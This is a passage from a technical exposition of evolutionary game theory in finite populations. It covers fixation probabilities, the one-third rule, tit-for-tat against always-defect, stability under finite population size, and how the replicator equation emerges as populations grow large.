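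In the remaining third of cases, the lines of the focal player and the competitor merge first, which ends the contest between them. Since the population started with a single A, a focal A player can have an A partner only if their lines have joined, which accounts for one part in three.

The argument requires that three lines almost never merge at once. This is true if no individual produces a large fraction of the next generation, and Lessard thinks that real populations seldom violate this condition. When family sizes are very unequal, triple mergers become common and reduce the time in which an A player would have had an A partner. If the third line joins in half of all mergers between two given lines, for example, the fraction falls from a third to a quarter. The barrier must then be below a quarter, so very unequal families make it harder for TFT to pass the neutral test. Lessard concluded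 in a 2007 paper that cooperation is less likely to evolve when the distribution of family sizes is highly skewed.

The rule also depends on how payoffs translate into success. In *Universality of weak selection*, Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010) examined models of imitation in which the chance of copying someone can be any non-decreasing function of the payoff difference. The rule holds if players with equal payoffs sometimes copy each other and if a tiny payoff difference changes the chance of copying proportionately. The exact function otherwise makes no difference, because a steeper function has the same effect as a higher selection intensity. Moran processes behave similarly as long as fitness rises in proportion to small payoffs.

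Wu and colleagues then built models that break the rule by making the effect depend on the cube of the payoff difference. Halving the difference cuts its effect to an eighth, so small leads and deficits have little effect compared with large ones. This helps a strategy with a low barrier, because its largest lead, when it is common, is bigger than its largest deficit, when it is rare. Averaging the cubes over the triangle of weights gives a threshold of about 0.38 for a large population. If fitness contains the cube of the payoff, there is no fixed threshold, because adding the same amount to every payoff changes the result even though x* stays the same.

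Cubic responses are a mathematical device, and nothing in the paper suggests that animals or people follow them. The same is true of a more drastic case in *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (2018), where some ways of converting payoffs into fitness reverse the rule, so that A needs a barrier above one third. This happens only if a slightly higher payoff reduces an individual's success. The examples show the theorem's limits, but they give little reason to doubt it where higher payoffs bring proportionately more offspring or imitators.

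### Populations that grow

A more realistic difficulty is that many populations change size. In *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants*, Ashcroft, Smith and colleagues (2016) simulated a population that starts with 99 B players and one A player. Individuals compete by imitation, as in the Fermi process, while a separate process adds offspring of both types at the same rate per head. Growth favours neither strategy directly, and without selection A's chance of taking over remains 1 in 100, its share of the starting population.

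In populations of constant size, the simulated game follows the one-third rule. As selection becomes slightly stronger, A's chance rises if the barrier is below one third and falls if it is above. Ashcroft and colleagues then let the population grow with the square root of time and ran a million simulations for each setting. In these growing populations, A's chance could rise with stronger selection even when the barrier was at or somewhat above one third.

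While the population is small, random drift carries A past the barrier in some runs. As the population grows, drift weakens relative to selection, so A becomes less likely to fall back in those runs and less likely to cross the barrier in the others. Growth therefore helps only if A crosses early in enough runs. With a barrier of one fifth and fairly weak selection, A does best when the population grows at an intermediate speed. If the population grows very fast, A has no time to spread by chance and almost always dies out.

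*Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that no similar rule may exist for populations whose size fluctuates. This evidence is indirect because the paper's approximation applies only when the barrier is close to one half. The growth simulations are stronger evidence that a changing population size can move the threshold, but they cover only one family of games and one form of growth.

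### Games with more than two players

So far the game group size n has been two. Kurokawa and Ihara in 2009, and Gokhale and Traulsen in 2010, extended the rule to larger groups drawn at random from the population. Let a_k be the payoff to an A player with k other A players in its group, and b_k the payoff to a B player in the same company. In a large population under weak selection, A passes the neutral test if

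n a_0 + (n − 1)a_1 + … + a_{n−1} > n b_0 + (n − 1)b_1 + … + b_{n−1}.

For n = 2 this is 2b + a > 2d + c, the original rule. The weights again come from the average invasion attempt, during which a player in a group of three has no A partners half of the time, one a third of the time and two a sixth of the time. Lessard proved that the condition holds for the same broad class of models as the two-player rule. *Evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2014) gives the counterpart of risk dominance, in which ρ_A > ρ_B when the a_k add up to more than the b_k, with no weights.

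The link between the one-third rule and the invasion barrier does not hold in groups of more than two players. In a group of n players, the payoff difference between A and B is no longer a straight line in the share of A, and it can cross zero up to n − 1 times. Even if it crosses only once, the position of the crossing does not determine whether selection favors A replacing B. Suppose that in groups of three, an A player with two B partners earns 1 point less than a B player would.

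In one version of the three-player game, A breaks even with one A partner and gains an advantage only with two. It passes the neutral test if that advantage exceeds 3 points, which corresponds to a barrier below 0.37. In another version, A has the same advantage with one A partner as with two. It then passes if the advantage exceeds 1 point, which corresponds to a barrier below 0.29. A barrier of one third is therefore low enough in the first version but too high in the second.

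In the simplest public goods game, each cooperator contributes C to a pot, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among all n players. Whatever the other players do, a cooperator earns rC/n − C more than a defector would in the same group. In a large population, cooperators meet the rule's condition only if r is larger than n, in which case each contributor gets back more than C from their own contribution and there is no dilemma. As in the donation game, weak selection in a well-mixed population does not help cooperators who contribute regardless of what others do. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* extends this kind of analysis to populations divided into communities, and its expansion explicitly requires w × N to approach zero.

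### Regular networks

All these models let everyone meet everyone. On a regular network, each individual instead has the same number k of neighbours and plays only with them. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, derived fixation probabilities for such networks under weak selection. An individual reproduces with a probability that depends on its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Their main subject is games with three strategies, but for two strategies on a large network the condition for A to pass the neutral test is

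(k + 1)(a − c) > (2k − 1)(d − b).

If both strategies are best replies to themselves, this means x* < (k + 1)/(3k). The barrier must be below 4/9 with three neighbours and below 11/30 with ten, and the threshold approaches one third as the number of neighbours grows. The condition is therefore easier to meet on a sparse network, since A players tend to have other A players next to them. In the three-round game, TFT meets the condition on a large network of this kind, though it fails in well-mixed populations of every size. Dubey and Chakraborty use an approximation that tracks pairs of neighbours and ignores longer chains of connections, so the exact thresholds may differ on real networks.

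Their three-strategy results support the same conclusion. In a coordination game, where each strategy is the best reply to itself, they started with ten mutants of two types in populations of up to 200. When individuals had fewer than a critical number of neighbours, only the strategy with the highest payoff against itself withstood both invasion and replacement. They suggest that a small cluster of dissenters could overturn an established convention if people interact with only a few others.

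Unconditional cooperators still fail on these networks, because in the donation game a − c = −C and d − b = C, so the left side is negative and the right side is positive. But if a random individual dies first and its neighbours then compete to fill the gap, cooperators pass the neutral test on a large network when B/C exceeds k. For a single donation game, the condition in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* gives the same threshold.

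## Why very small populations work against helpers

TFT needs at least three or four players before selection favours its takeover, and in a well-mixed population selection never favours unconditional cooperators. Part of the reason is that in a population of fixed size, everyone a cooperator helps is also a rival for the next vacancy, an effect the replicator equation leaves out. The fewer rivals there are, the more helping one of them lowers the helper's own chance of filling that vacancy. Nowak and colleagues give this as the reason TFT does badly in very small populations.

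### The payoff gap in the donation game

Suppose that i of the N individuals cooperate. A cooperator then has i − 1 cooperators among its N − 1 partners, and a defector has i. Their average payoffs are

B(i − 1)/(N − 1) − C for a cooperator and Bi/(N − 1) for a defector,

so a cooperator earns C + B/(N − 1) less than a defector. The number of cooperators cancels out, which means that the gap is the same in every mixture. C is the cost of helping, and B/(N − 1) is the amount by which one cooperator's help raises the average payoff of each rival. With B = 3 and C = 1, the gap is 4 points in a population of two, 1.33 in a population of ten and 1.03 in a population of a hundred. In an infinite population it is 1.

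Two games from Taylor and colleagues isolate the second term. In the first, both types earn 3 points against A and 1 against B. Playing A gives the partner 2 extra points without changing the player's own payoff, so the two strategies are equal under the replicator equation. In a finite population, however, the helpers are 2/(N − 1) points behind, and selection favours B. The second game has payoffs a = 2.07, b = 1.07, c = 2 and d = 1. A helper gives its partner 1 extra point and gains 0.07 itself, but it falls behind in every population of up to 15 because 1/(N − 1) is then larger than 0.07.

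A constant gap makes the fixation probability easy to find. The weak-selection formula adds up the payoff differences with weights N − 1, N − 2 and so on down to 1, and these weights sum to N(N − 1)/2. For a single cooperator among defectors, the result is

ρ ≈ 1/N − (w/2)[C + (B − C)/N].

The bracket is positive at every population size because B is larger than C, so ρ is always below 1/N. The same holds under stronger selection, because defectors are fitter in every mixture. Finite size therefore never makes one-shot cooperation favoured in a well-mixed population of fixed size. A cooperator can still take over by luck, as these figures for B = 3, C = 1 and w = 0.001 show:

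| N | Payoff gap | Fixation probability ρ | Neutral benchmark 1/N | Nρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 49.9% | 50% | 0.998 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 9.94% | 10% | 0.994 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 0.95% | 1% | 0.95 |

For an unconditional cooperator, the payoff gap is largest in a population of two, but Nρ is closest to 1 there. In a pair, a single replacement can complete the takeover, so the disadvantage has little time to act. In a population of a hundred, the cooperator's descendants have to pass through 99 mixtures of cooperators and defectors, and they are at a disadvantage in all of them.

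### Spite and Schaffer's condition

If helping a rival is a handicap, harming one might be an advantage. The biologist W. D. Hamilton explored this possibility in 1970 and called it spite. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) defines spite as a willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more. Suppose an individual gives up C of its own payoff to reduce one rival's payoff by H. This lowers the average payoff of its N − 1 rivals by H/(N − 1), so the individual gains relative to that average only if H is larger than (N − 1)C. In a population of two, H only has to exceed C. In a population of a hundred, H has to be more than 99 times C, because the other 98 individuals benefit from the victim's loss without giving up anything.

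Hamilton's rule for helping relatives says that selection favours help if rB > C, where B is the benefit to the recipient, C is the cost to the helper and r is their relatedness. For two strategies, r is the share of cooperators among a cooperator's partners minus their share among a defector's partners. In a well-mixed population of N with i cooperators, r is (i − 1)/(N − 1) − i/(N − 1), or −1/(N − 1). It is negative because nobody can be their own partner, which makes random partners slightly less alike than average. The rule then requires −B/(N − 1) > C, which is also the condition for cooperators to earn more than defectors, and this is impossible if helping has a cost.

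Morgan and Steiglitz point out that the standard replicator equation rules out spite. They propose a modified equation in which selection depends on local outcomes rather than the state of the whole population. Population size is not the only thing that matters, because a player whose only rival is its current opponent is in the same position as a member of a population of two, however many other individuals exist.

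Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, built the effect into the definition of evolutionary stability. As Taylor and colleagues explain, Schaffer's starting point was that the strategy with the highest absolute payoff need not have the highest payoff relative to others when the population is finite. The natural test is therefore whether a lone mutant does better than the residents around it, counting what the residents gain or lose by meeting the mutant. If B is the resident strategy in a two-player game, it passes when

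b ≤ [c + d(N − 2)]/(N − 1).

The classical definition compares b with d, because in an infinite population residents almost never meet the mutant. In Schaffer's condition, the payoff c, which a resident earns from the mutant, has a weight of 1/(N − 1).

At N = 2 that weight is 1 and d drops out, leaving b ≤ c. A population with one A player and one B player has only one possible match, in which A earns b and B earns c. The payoffs a and d could arise only after one type had taken over. A is therefore more likely than not to take over if b > c, even if two A players would do terribly together. Taylor and colleagues prove that if b > c, selection favours A replacing B and opposes the reverse at every N below some threshold that depends on the game.

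This inequality tends to work against cooperative strategies. In the donation game, a cooperator who meets a defector earns −C while the defector earns B. TFT also earns less than AllD when the two meet.

### A dominant strategy that loses in small populations

The handicap can even reverse the outcome of a game in which helping gives the higher payoff. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, A scores a = 3.1 against A and b = 1.02 against B, while B scores c = 3 against A and d = 1 against B. A does better than B against either partner, by 0.1 or 0.02, so it dominates in an infinite population. But these gains are much smaller than the benefit A gives its partner, which scores 2 to 2.08 more than it would against B.

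In a population of ten with five players of each type, A players average 1.94 points and B players 2.11. Each B player has five A partners and each A player has only four, and that one missing partner outweighs everything A gains from its own choice. When fitness equals payoff (w = 1), the outcome changes four times as the population grows:

| N | Lone A among B players | Lone B among A players | A replacing B | B replacing A |
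|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 21 | Less fit | Fitter | Opposed | Favoured |
| 22 to 30 | Less fit | Less fit | Opposed | Favoured |
| 31 to 50 | Less fit | Less fit | Opposed | Opposed |
| 51 to 101 | Less fit | Less fit | Favoured | Opposed |
| 102 or more | Fitter | Less fit | Favoured | Opposed |

Selection favours B up to a population of 30. From 51 it favours A, although a lone A player still starts at a disadvantage. A becomes fitter in every mixture, as it is in the infinite model, only when the population reaches 102. These boundaries depend somewhat on the selection intensity. Under weak selection, the theorem shows that B's takeover has an advantage only up to 28, and A's takeover has one from 45.

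The correction has a simple form for any two-player game. If L is A's payoff lead in an infinite population with the same shares of A and B, its lead in a finite population is

[N × L − (a − d)]/(N − 1).

The correction subtracts a − d, whatever the mixture. By definition, players of a cooperative strategy do better with each other than players of the alternative do with each other, so a is larger than d and the correction always works against cooperators. In the example, a − d is 2.1 and L is never more than 0.1, so N has to be large for N × L to exceed a − d. When a is smaller than d, the correction helps the strategy instead.

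### Stability in a finite population

In the example, A is the only strategy that meets the classical definition of evolutionary stability, yet selection favors B replacing it in any population of up to 30. Nowak and colleagues' definition for finite populations, ESS_N, covers such cases by requiring a resident strategy to resist both invasion and replacement. The invasion condition is Schaffer's test with a strict inequality. Under weak selection, the replacement condition is the inequality behind the one-third rule, reversed. If there are more than two strategies, the resident has to meet both conditions against each of the others.

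At w = 1, where the table replaces the weak-selection inequalities, only B is an ESS_N in populations of up to 30, both strategies are from 31 to 50, and only A is from 51 upward. The classical condition is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary in small populations, because A meets it without being an ESS_N and B is an ESS_N without meeting it. Nowak and colleagues give another example, under weak selection, in which B dominates A in the infinite model. Only A is an ESS_N up to N = 17, both are from 18 to 21, and only B is from 22 upward.

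In large populations, the classical stability condition is necessary but not sufficient for a strategy to be an ESS_N. Nowak and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which both strategies, A and B, are classically stable. Only B is an ESS_N up to N = 12, both are from 13 to 52, and only A is from 53 onwards. At N = 53, B still resists invasion but no longer resists replacement.

The classical condition, that a resident strategy is the best reply to itself, can give weak protection against a mutant. Nowak and colleagues calculate the highest possible chance that a mutant replaces such a resident by letting the mutant's payoff against its own kind grow without limit and setting the resident's payoff against the mutant to zero. At w = 1, the chance approaches b/(b + d) even in very large populations. With b = 9 and d = 10, as for TFT and AllD, that is 9/19, or 47 per cent. The outcome depends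 on whether the first mutant reproduces before it dies, since two mutants have an overwhelming advantage. No real game has unlimited payoffs, but the calculation explains why resistance to a single mutant is not enough to prevent replacement.

Criticism of the classical definition is older than ESS_N. Gokhale and Traulsen credit Thomas and Pohley with an early demonstration that it fails in finite populations, and *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* lists several earlier and alternative definitions besides Schaffer's. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* argues that finite population size is not the only reason the classical definition and ESS_N disagree. That seems right, because the replacement condition in ESS_N concerns the whole path to a takeover, while the classical definition concerns a small fraction of mutants. The invasion condition differs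 from the classical definition only because N is finite.

### When one game takes in much of the population

A cooperator helps one rival at a time in a two-player game, but n − 1 rivals at once in a public goods game with groups of size n, and a group may include a large part of the population. If n equals the population size N, everyone is in the same group and receives the same benefit, so whoever contributes least always has the highest payoff.

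Souza, Pacheco and Santos (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games*, examined what happens as groups grow to nearly the size of the population. In the snowdrift game, drivers are stuck behind a bank of snow, and all of them get home if enough of them shovel. Those who shovel share the work. In an infinite population, shovellers and free riders can coexist if there are enough shovellers at the start. In one example with a population of 50, at least five members of a group have to shovel, and getting home is worth five times the total effort of shovelling. As group size rises from 10 to 40, the range of mixtures in which shovellers do better than free riders narrows, and when group size is close to 50, shovellers never do better.

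Souza and colleagues apply this to an Amish community that builds its own church. Everyone is asked to help and everyone benefits, so n equals N, and the model predicts that nobody will help unless the community enforces it. They note that communities often enforce this kind of help.

Molina and Earn (2024), in *Effects of group size and population size on the evolutionary stability*, found a sharper difference between finite and infinite populations in games where players choose how much to contribute. In many such games, the infinite-population model has a stable level of cooperation, but no finite population does, however large. Finite populations instead evolve towards contributing nothing.

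*The good, the finite, and the infinite* (Molina, 2016), a doctoral thesis, gives an earlier version of the proof and sets out its assumptions. The population has a constant size, and the game is played in randomly formed groups of n. Fitness rises in proportion to the average payoff, and at most two contribution levels are present at any time. Each unit a player contributes reduces that player's payoff by one unit. The benefit to each member depends on the group's total contribution. Over a middle range of totals, an extra unit of contribution raises every member's benefit by more than one unit, and outside that range it raises it by less. No player gains by providing the whole good alone, but a player whose companions all contribute the stable amount does better by contributing too.

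Let s be the benefit that one extra unit brings to each member of the group. Now suppose that a single mutant contributes slightly less than the residents, by an amount ε. It saves ε and loses sε in benefits. Its n − 1 companions also lose sε each, which lowers the average payoff of all N − 1 residents by sε(n − 1)/(N − 1). Relative to the residents, the mutant therefore gains

ε[1 − s(N − n)/(N − 1)].

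In an infinite population with groups of fixed size, the fraction is 1 and the gain vanishes at s = 1, which is therefore the stable contribution. In a finite population the mutant still gains ε(n − 1)/(N − 1) at that point, because contributing less lowers its rivals' payoffs as well as its own. Molina proves that slightly less generous mutants remain fitter than the residents however many mutants there are, so selection favours the complete replacement of the residents. This holds for the Moran process, the Wright–Fisher process and any other process in which the fitter type tends to increase.

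Cooperation can be stable in a finite population only if the benefit curve is steep enough somewhere for s to equal (N − 1)/(N − n) = 1 + (n − 1)/(N − n). In Molina's numerical example, s never exceeds about 1.05, so groups of ten need a population of at least 190, or 19 groups, for cooperation to be stable. As the population shrinks towards this limit, the stable level of cooperation falls only slightly. Each member of a group of ten contributes about 4.4 units in the infinite model, and any stable nonzero contribution in a finite population is at least 4.2. Below the limit, the only stable contribution is zero.

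Whether the obstacle persists as the population size N grows depends on what happens to the group size n. If groups stay at ten members, (n − 1)/(N − n) shrinks towards zero and the obstacle disappears. If the population consists of a fixed number of groups, n grows with N and the obstacle remains. With two groups, the example has no cooperative level at any population size. With 20 groups, it has none once each group has 24 or more members. Molina and Earn express this as a critical ratio of group size to population size, which itself depends on N. In the example, the ratio is about 5 per cent for a population of a thousand. The obstacle is therefore serious in villages or small colonies where a good reaches a sizeable part of the population, but not in small groups within a very large population.

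*On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* (Molina and Earn, 2021) reports that such inferences can be wrong even when groups are small. In one of its games, the population is 200, groups have five members, and residents contribute 0.2571 units. Mutants that contribute almost the same amount are less fit while they are rare, but they took over more often than one time in 200 across ten million simulation runs for each mutant contribution. The residents' strategy therefore resists invasion but not replacement, so it is not an ESS_N. Such cases may be uncommon in practice, because they require benefits that accelerate as contributions rise. By the thesis's criterion, a population near such a strategy evolves away from it in small steps, and it is unclear how residents would have come to play it.

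The 2021 paper also identifies games in which the infinite model approximates large finite populations well. Let B″ and C″ be the second derivatives of the benefit and cost curves at the infinite model's stable contribution, which measure how sharply the curves bend upwards. If (2n − 1)B″ is smaller than C″ and n stays fixed, every sufficiently large population has a stable contribution close to the infinite one, regardless of how individuals reproduce or imitate one another. Molina's example with groups of ten meets this condition, since its benefit curve bends downwards at that point and its cost curve is straight. If (2n − 1)B″ is larger than C″, stability against replacement can depend on the process of reproduction or imitation, even in arbitrarily large populations.

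## Why the odds fall in large populations, and how the replicator equation emerges

Nowak and colleagues found that selection favours TFT only in populations of intermediate size. The range has a lower limit because TFT helps its few rivals, and an upper limit because of the invasion barrier.

The barrier x* is a share of the population, so a mutant's lineage, which grows by one individual at a time, has to reach about x*N members by luck before selection starts to help it. In the ten-round game, where x* is 1/17, TFT earns the same payoff as AllD when it has (N + 20)/17 players. The 20 is a − d, the correction for players not playing themselves. TFT needs about 7 players in a population of 100, 60 in a population of 1,000 and 589 in a population of 10,000.

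A takeover has two stages: reaching the barrier and going on from there. For w = 0.1, the chances of completing each stage are:

| N | TFT players at the barrier | TFT reaches it | A neutral mutant reaches that number | TFT takes over from there | A neutral type takes over from there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 0.52% | 1.7% | 48% | 6.0% |
| 5,000 | 295 | 0.0004% | 0.34% | 50% | 5.9% |

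In the population of 1,000, selection cuts TFT's chance of reaching the barrier to about a third of a neutral mutant's. Once there, TFT is eight times as likely as a neutral type to take over the population, so its overall chance is about 2.5 times the neutral one. In the population of 5,000, TFT still has roughly an eightfold advantage once it reaches the barrier, because its chance of taking over from there stays close to one half and a neutral type's stays close to 1/17. But selection now cuts TFT's chance of reaching the barrier to less than 1/800 of a neutral mutant's.

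### The exponential loss

The fixation formula shows how fast the first stage gets harder. Its sum contains products of the fitness ratios g_i/f_i, and a product of ratios is the exponential of a sum of logarithms. In a large population, the ratio depends almost entirely on the share x = i/N and changes little from one state to the next. The sum of logarithms up to k players is then close to N times an area:

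Π_{i=1}^{k} g_i/f_i ≈ exp[N ∫_0^{k/N} ln(g(x)/f(x)) dx].

Below the barrier AllD is fitter, so ln(g/f) is positive and the area grows with k. Above the barrier the logarithm is negative and the area shrinks again. The largest product is therefore the one at the barrier, and it is about e^{NI}, where

I = ∫_0^{x*} ln(g(x)/f(x)) dx.

Products near the barrier are almost as large, over a range of states whose width grows with √N. Together they make up nearly the whole sum, which gives the result in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*:

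ρ ≈ K e^{−NI}/√N,

where K depends on the payoffs and on w but not on N.

In the ten-round game with w = 0.1, a TFT player has fitness f = 1.8 + 2.1x and an AllD player has fitness g = 1.9 + 0.4x. ln(g/f) is ln(1.9/1.8) = 0.054 at x = 0 and falls almost in a straight line to zero at x = 1/17. The area under it is therefore close to that of a triangle, ½ × 0.054 × 1/17, or about 0.0016. K is about 0.36.

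An exponent of 0.0016 per individual is tiny, and in a population of a hundred it hardly matters. But every additional thousand individuals divides ρ by almost five, apart from the slower effect of √N. The fixation formula gives these values:

| N | Fixation probability ρ | Neutral benchmark 1/N | Nρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26.2% | 25% | 1.05 |
| 10 | 15.2% | 10% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 1% | 4.0 |
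| 250 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 4.6 |
| 500 | 0.81% | 0.2% | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.25% | 0.1% | 2.5 |
| 1,730 | 0.058% | 0.058% | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.0002% | 0.02% | 0.01 |

The fixation probability falls with each increase in population size in the table. Nρ rises to a peak of about 4.6 in a population of around 250, then falls and drops below 1 at about 1,730. A lone TFT player is thus much more likely to take over a population of four than one of 250, but selection contributes far more to its success in the larger population. In a population of 10,000, its chance of taking over is about one in 1.8 billion.

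The favourable range can be much narrower. In the earlier game from Taylor and colleagues, with a = 2.9, b = 1.8, c = 2.2 and d = 2, it runs from 10 to 76. The barrier is 2/9 and, with w = 1, the exponent I is about 0.011, seven times as large as in the TFT example. Even within the favourable range, selection helps A only modestly, with Nρ at about 1.16 in a population of 30. In populations of two or three, selection opposes A and favours B replacing it. From 77 upwards, selection opposes either strategy replacing the other, which protects whichever is already established.

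### Weak selection first or large numbers first

Selection opposes TFT in populations above 1,730 and Taylor and colleagues' A above 76, although the barriers in both games are below one third. The one-third rule predicts that selection will favour A in every sufficiently large population in such games, but only if selection is weak enough, and how weak it must be depends on N. In Taylor and colleagues' game, weak selection favours A whenever N > 6, with no upper limit. The limit of 76 appears only because w is 1.

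The same thing happens to TFT as w varies. Selection favours it from N = 4 upwards at each of the intensities below, but the upper limit moves:

| w | AllD's fitness lead over a lone TFT player, large N | TFT favoured up to N of about | N × w at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 880 | 880 |
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 1,730 | 173 |
| 0.01 | 0.9% | 10,200 | 102 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 95,000 | 95 |

Whether selection favours TFT in a large population under weak selection depends on which limit is taken first. Selection opposes TFT at any fixed w once the population is large enough, but it favours TFT in any fixed population of four or more if w is small enough.

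Sample and Allen gave the two orders precise definitions. In the wN limit, one fixes a large N and then makes w as small as that N requires. In the Nw limit, one fixes a small w and then makes N as large as that w requires. Their simplest illustration is a mutant with a constant fitness advantage s, whose chance of taking over is about 1/N + s/2 in the wN limit and about s in the Nw limit. With a 1 per cent advantage, the chance is 10.45 per cent in a population of ten, close to the 10.5 per cent given by the first formula. In a population of 10,000 it is 0.99 per cent, close to the 1 per cent given by the second formula, whereas the first would give only 0.51 per cent.

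For games, the wN limit gives

ρ ≈ 1/N + (w/6)(a + 2b − c − 2d),

which contains the one-third rule. In the Nw limit, ρ goes to zero whenever b is no greater than d, however good A is at playing itself. If b is greater than d, it still goes to zero when a + b < c + d, but approaches (b − d)w when a + b > c + d. These proofs confirm most of the earlier large-population results in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* and correct one borderline case.

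A fixation probability that goes to zero can still exceed the neutral benchmark of 1/N, which also goes to zero. If b = d and a > c, for example, the barrier is at zero and ρ falls only as 1/√N, so A exceeds the benchmark in large populations. For TFT, b is 9 and d is 10, and ρ falls exponentially. Sample and Allen show that in the Nw limit A can exceed the benchmark only if B is neither evolutionarily stable in the classical sense nor risk-dominant. AllD is classically stable, so TFT cannot exceed the benchmark in this limit. They found no counterpart of the one-third rule for this limit.

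The reverse test gives the same result in both orders. TFT passes it because a + b, which is 39, exceeds c + d, which is 24. In a population of 5,000, a lone TFT player has one chance in 500,000 of replacing AllD, but a lone AllD player's chance of replacing TFT is hundreds of orders of magnitude smaller.

### Why the product N × w decides

Between the two extremes lie all the cases in which N is large, w is small and neither is extreme relative to the other. A single formula covers them. For small w, ln(g/f) is close to w times AllD's payoff lead, and in a large population the sum over products becomes an integral:

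1/(Nρ) ≈ ∫_0^1 exp{Nw[(d − b)y − (a − b − c + d)y²/2]} dy.

N and w appear on the right-hand side only as a product. If Nw is very small, the exponential is nearly 1 plus its exponent, and integrating gives the wN formula, from which the one-third rule follows. If Nw is large, the exponential's peak at y = x* dominates the integral, and a strategy with b < d faces the exponential loss.

For TFT in the ten-round game, the expression in square brackets is y − 8.5y², which reaches its maximum of 1/34 at the barrier. Nρ rises to about 5 near Nw = 12 and returns to 1 near Nw = 95. With m rounds and the same single-round payoffs, the largest exponent is Nw/(4m − 6), so in longer games Nρ returns to 1 at a larger Nw.

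Traulsen and Hauert state that the one-third rule holds when Nw is far below 1, and that a strategy that does badly while rare has no significant chance of taking over when Nw is far above 1. How far above 1 Nw must be depends on the payoffs. In the TFT example, selection still favours TFT at Nw = 50, because its disadvantage while rare is only one point and lasts only until its share reaches 1/17. *Fixation in large populations* similarly describes one third as the critical share when random variation is very large.

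Anyone applying the one-third rule to a real population therefore needs an estimate of Nw as well as of the barrier.

### From single steps to a differential equation

The exponential loss explains why a lone cooperator has no chance in the infinite model. *Coevolutionary Dynamics* (Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert, 2005) shows how the replicator equation emerges from the finite model as N grows.

If N steps make one unit of time, each individual is replaced once per unit on average. In each step, the share x of A players rises by 1/N with probability U(x), falls by 1/N with probability D(x), and otherwise stays the same. The average change is (U − D)/N per step, or about U − D per unit of time. The variance is about (U + D)/N² per step, or (U + D)/N per unit of time. The average change per unit of time therefore does not depend on N, while the typical random deviation, the square root of the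 variance, shrinks as 1/√N.

The formal derivation starts from the master equation, which tracks the probability of every possible number of A players from one step to the next. Traulsen and colleagues rewrite it in terms of shares, expand it in powers of 1/N and drop the smallest terms. This yields a diffusion equation for the whole probability distribution. For a single population, the equivalent statement is

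dx/dt = U(x) − D(x) + √{[U(x) + D(x)]/N} ξ,

where ξ is random noise with an average of zero and no memory. Physicists call the first part the drift term, whereas biologists use "drift" for the random part, so "selection term" and "noise term" are safer names. The noise term is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, which keeps a lost strategy lost.

For a population with 10 per cent TFT players and w = 0.1, the two terms over one unit of time are:

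| N | Average change from selection | Typical random change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.32 percentage points | 4.3 percentage points |
| 10,000 | +0.32 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | +0.32 | 0.043 |

The effect of selection grows roughly in proportion to time, while random changes accumulate only in proportion to the square root of time. Selection can therefore eventually outweigh random change even in the population of 10,000, where random change is larger over a single unit of time.

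As N goes to infinity, the noise term vanishes. For the Moran process, this leaves

dx/dt = x(1 − x) w(π_A − π_B)/(1 − w + wπ̄),

where π̄ is the average payoff in the population. Game theorists call this the adjusted replicator equation. It differs from the standard one only by a positive factor, so the population moves in the same direction and has the same barrier, but at a different speed.

To obtain the standard equation, Traulsen and colleagues replaced reproduction with imitation. A randomly chosen individual compares its payoff with that of another and adopts the other's strategy with probability

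1/2 + (w/2) × (other's payoff − own payoff)/(largest possible difference).

In the Moran process, the chance of reproducing depends on everyone's fitness, whereas here an individual needs to know only two payoffs. As the population size N grows, the dynamics approach the replicator equation multiplied by a constant.

Simulations of a donation game with B = 1, C = 0.5 and w = 0.9 tested this convergence. Each population started with 10 per cent defectors, and their share was measured at the time when the replicator equation predicts 50 per cent. Across a million runs for each population size N, the gap between the average share and the predicted share shrank in proportion to 1/N, as did the variance between runs.

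### When the limit is a different equation

Some plausible rules of imitation do not lead to the replicator equation. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) examines players who meet one random partner, consider only the payoff from that game, and copy only individuals who did better. The large-population limit is still the replicator equation if the chance of copying is proportional to the payoff difference, but it is a different equation if the chance is a nonlinear function of that difference, as in the Fermi process.

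How much this matters depends on which payoffs players compare. If they compare average payoffs, any rule that favours the higher one preserves the barrier and changes only how fast the population evolves. If they compare the results of single games, the barrier can move. Suppose everyone always copies a player who scored higher in the latest match. A TFT player who met another TFT player has 30 points and outscores every AllD player, while a TFT player who met an AllD player has 9 and outscores none. Under this rule, unlike with averages, the size of the difference in scores doesn't matter, so TFT spreads only if more than half of TFT players have TFT partners, and the barrier rises from 1/17 to 1/2.

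Differences in speed can also matter when two populations evolve together. Traulsen and colleagues studied a game about parental care in which males are faithful or philandering and females are coy or fast. Each type's success depends on the mix in the other sex, which produces cycles. Under the standard replicator equation, the cycles repeat forever at the same size. Under the imitation rule, they grow in every finite population until one type disappears, though more slowly as N increases. Under the Moran process, they grow in small populations and shrink towards a stable mixture in populations above a critical size. Such cycles cannot occur with one population and two strategies, as in TFT against AllD.

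### How far a finite population can stray

Convergence in the limit does not say how large a population has to be. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, supplied a bound for a broad class of processes in which one individual at a time reconsiders its strategy. For two strategies in a single population, it says that

Pr(largest deviation up to time T ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^{−cε²N}

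once N is large enough. The deviation is the gap between the actual share and the share that the differential equation predicts from the same starting point. Their theorem assumes that the switching probabilities depend only on the shares. The Moran process meets this assumption except for corrections of order 1/N that arise because players do not play themselves.

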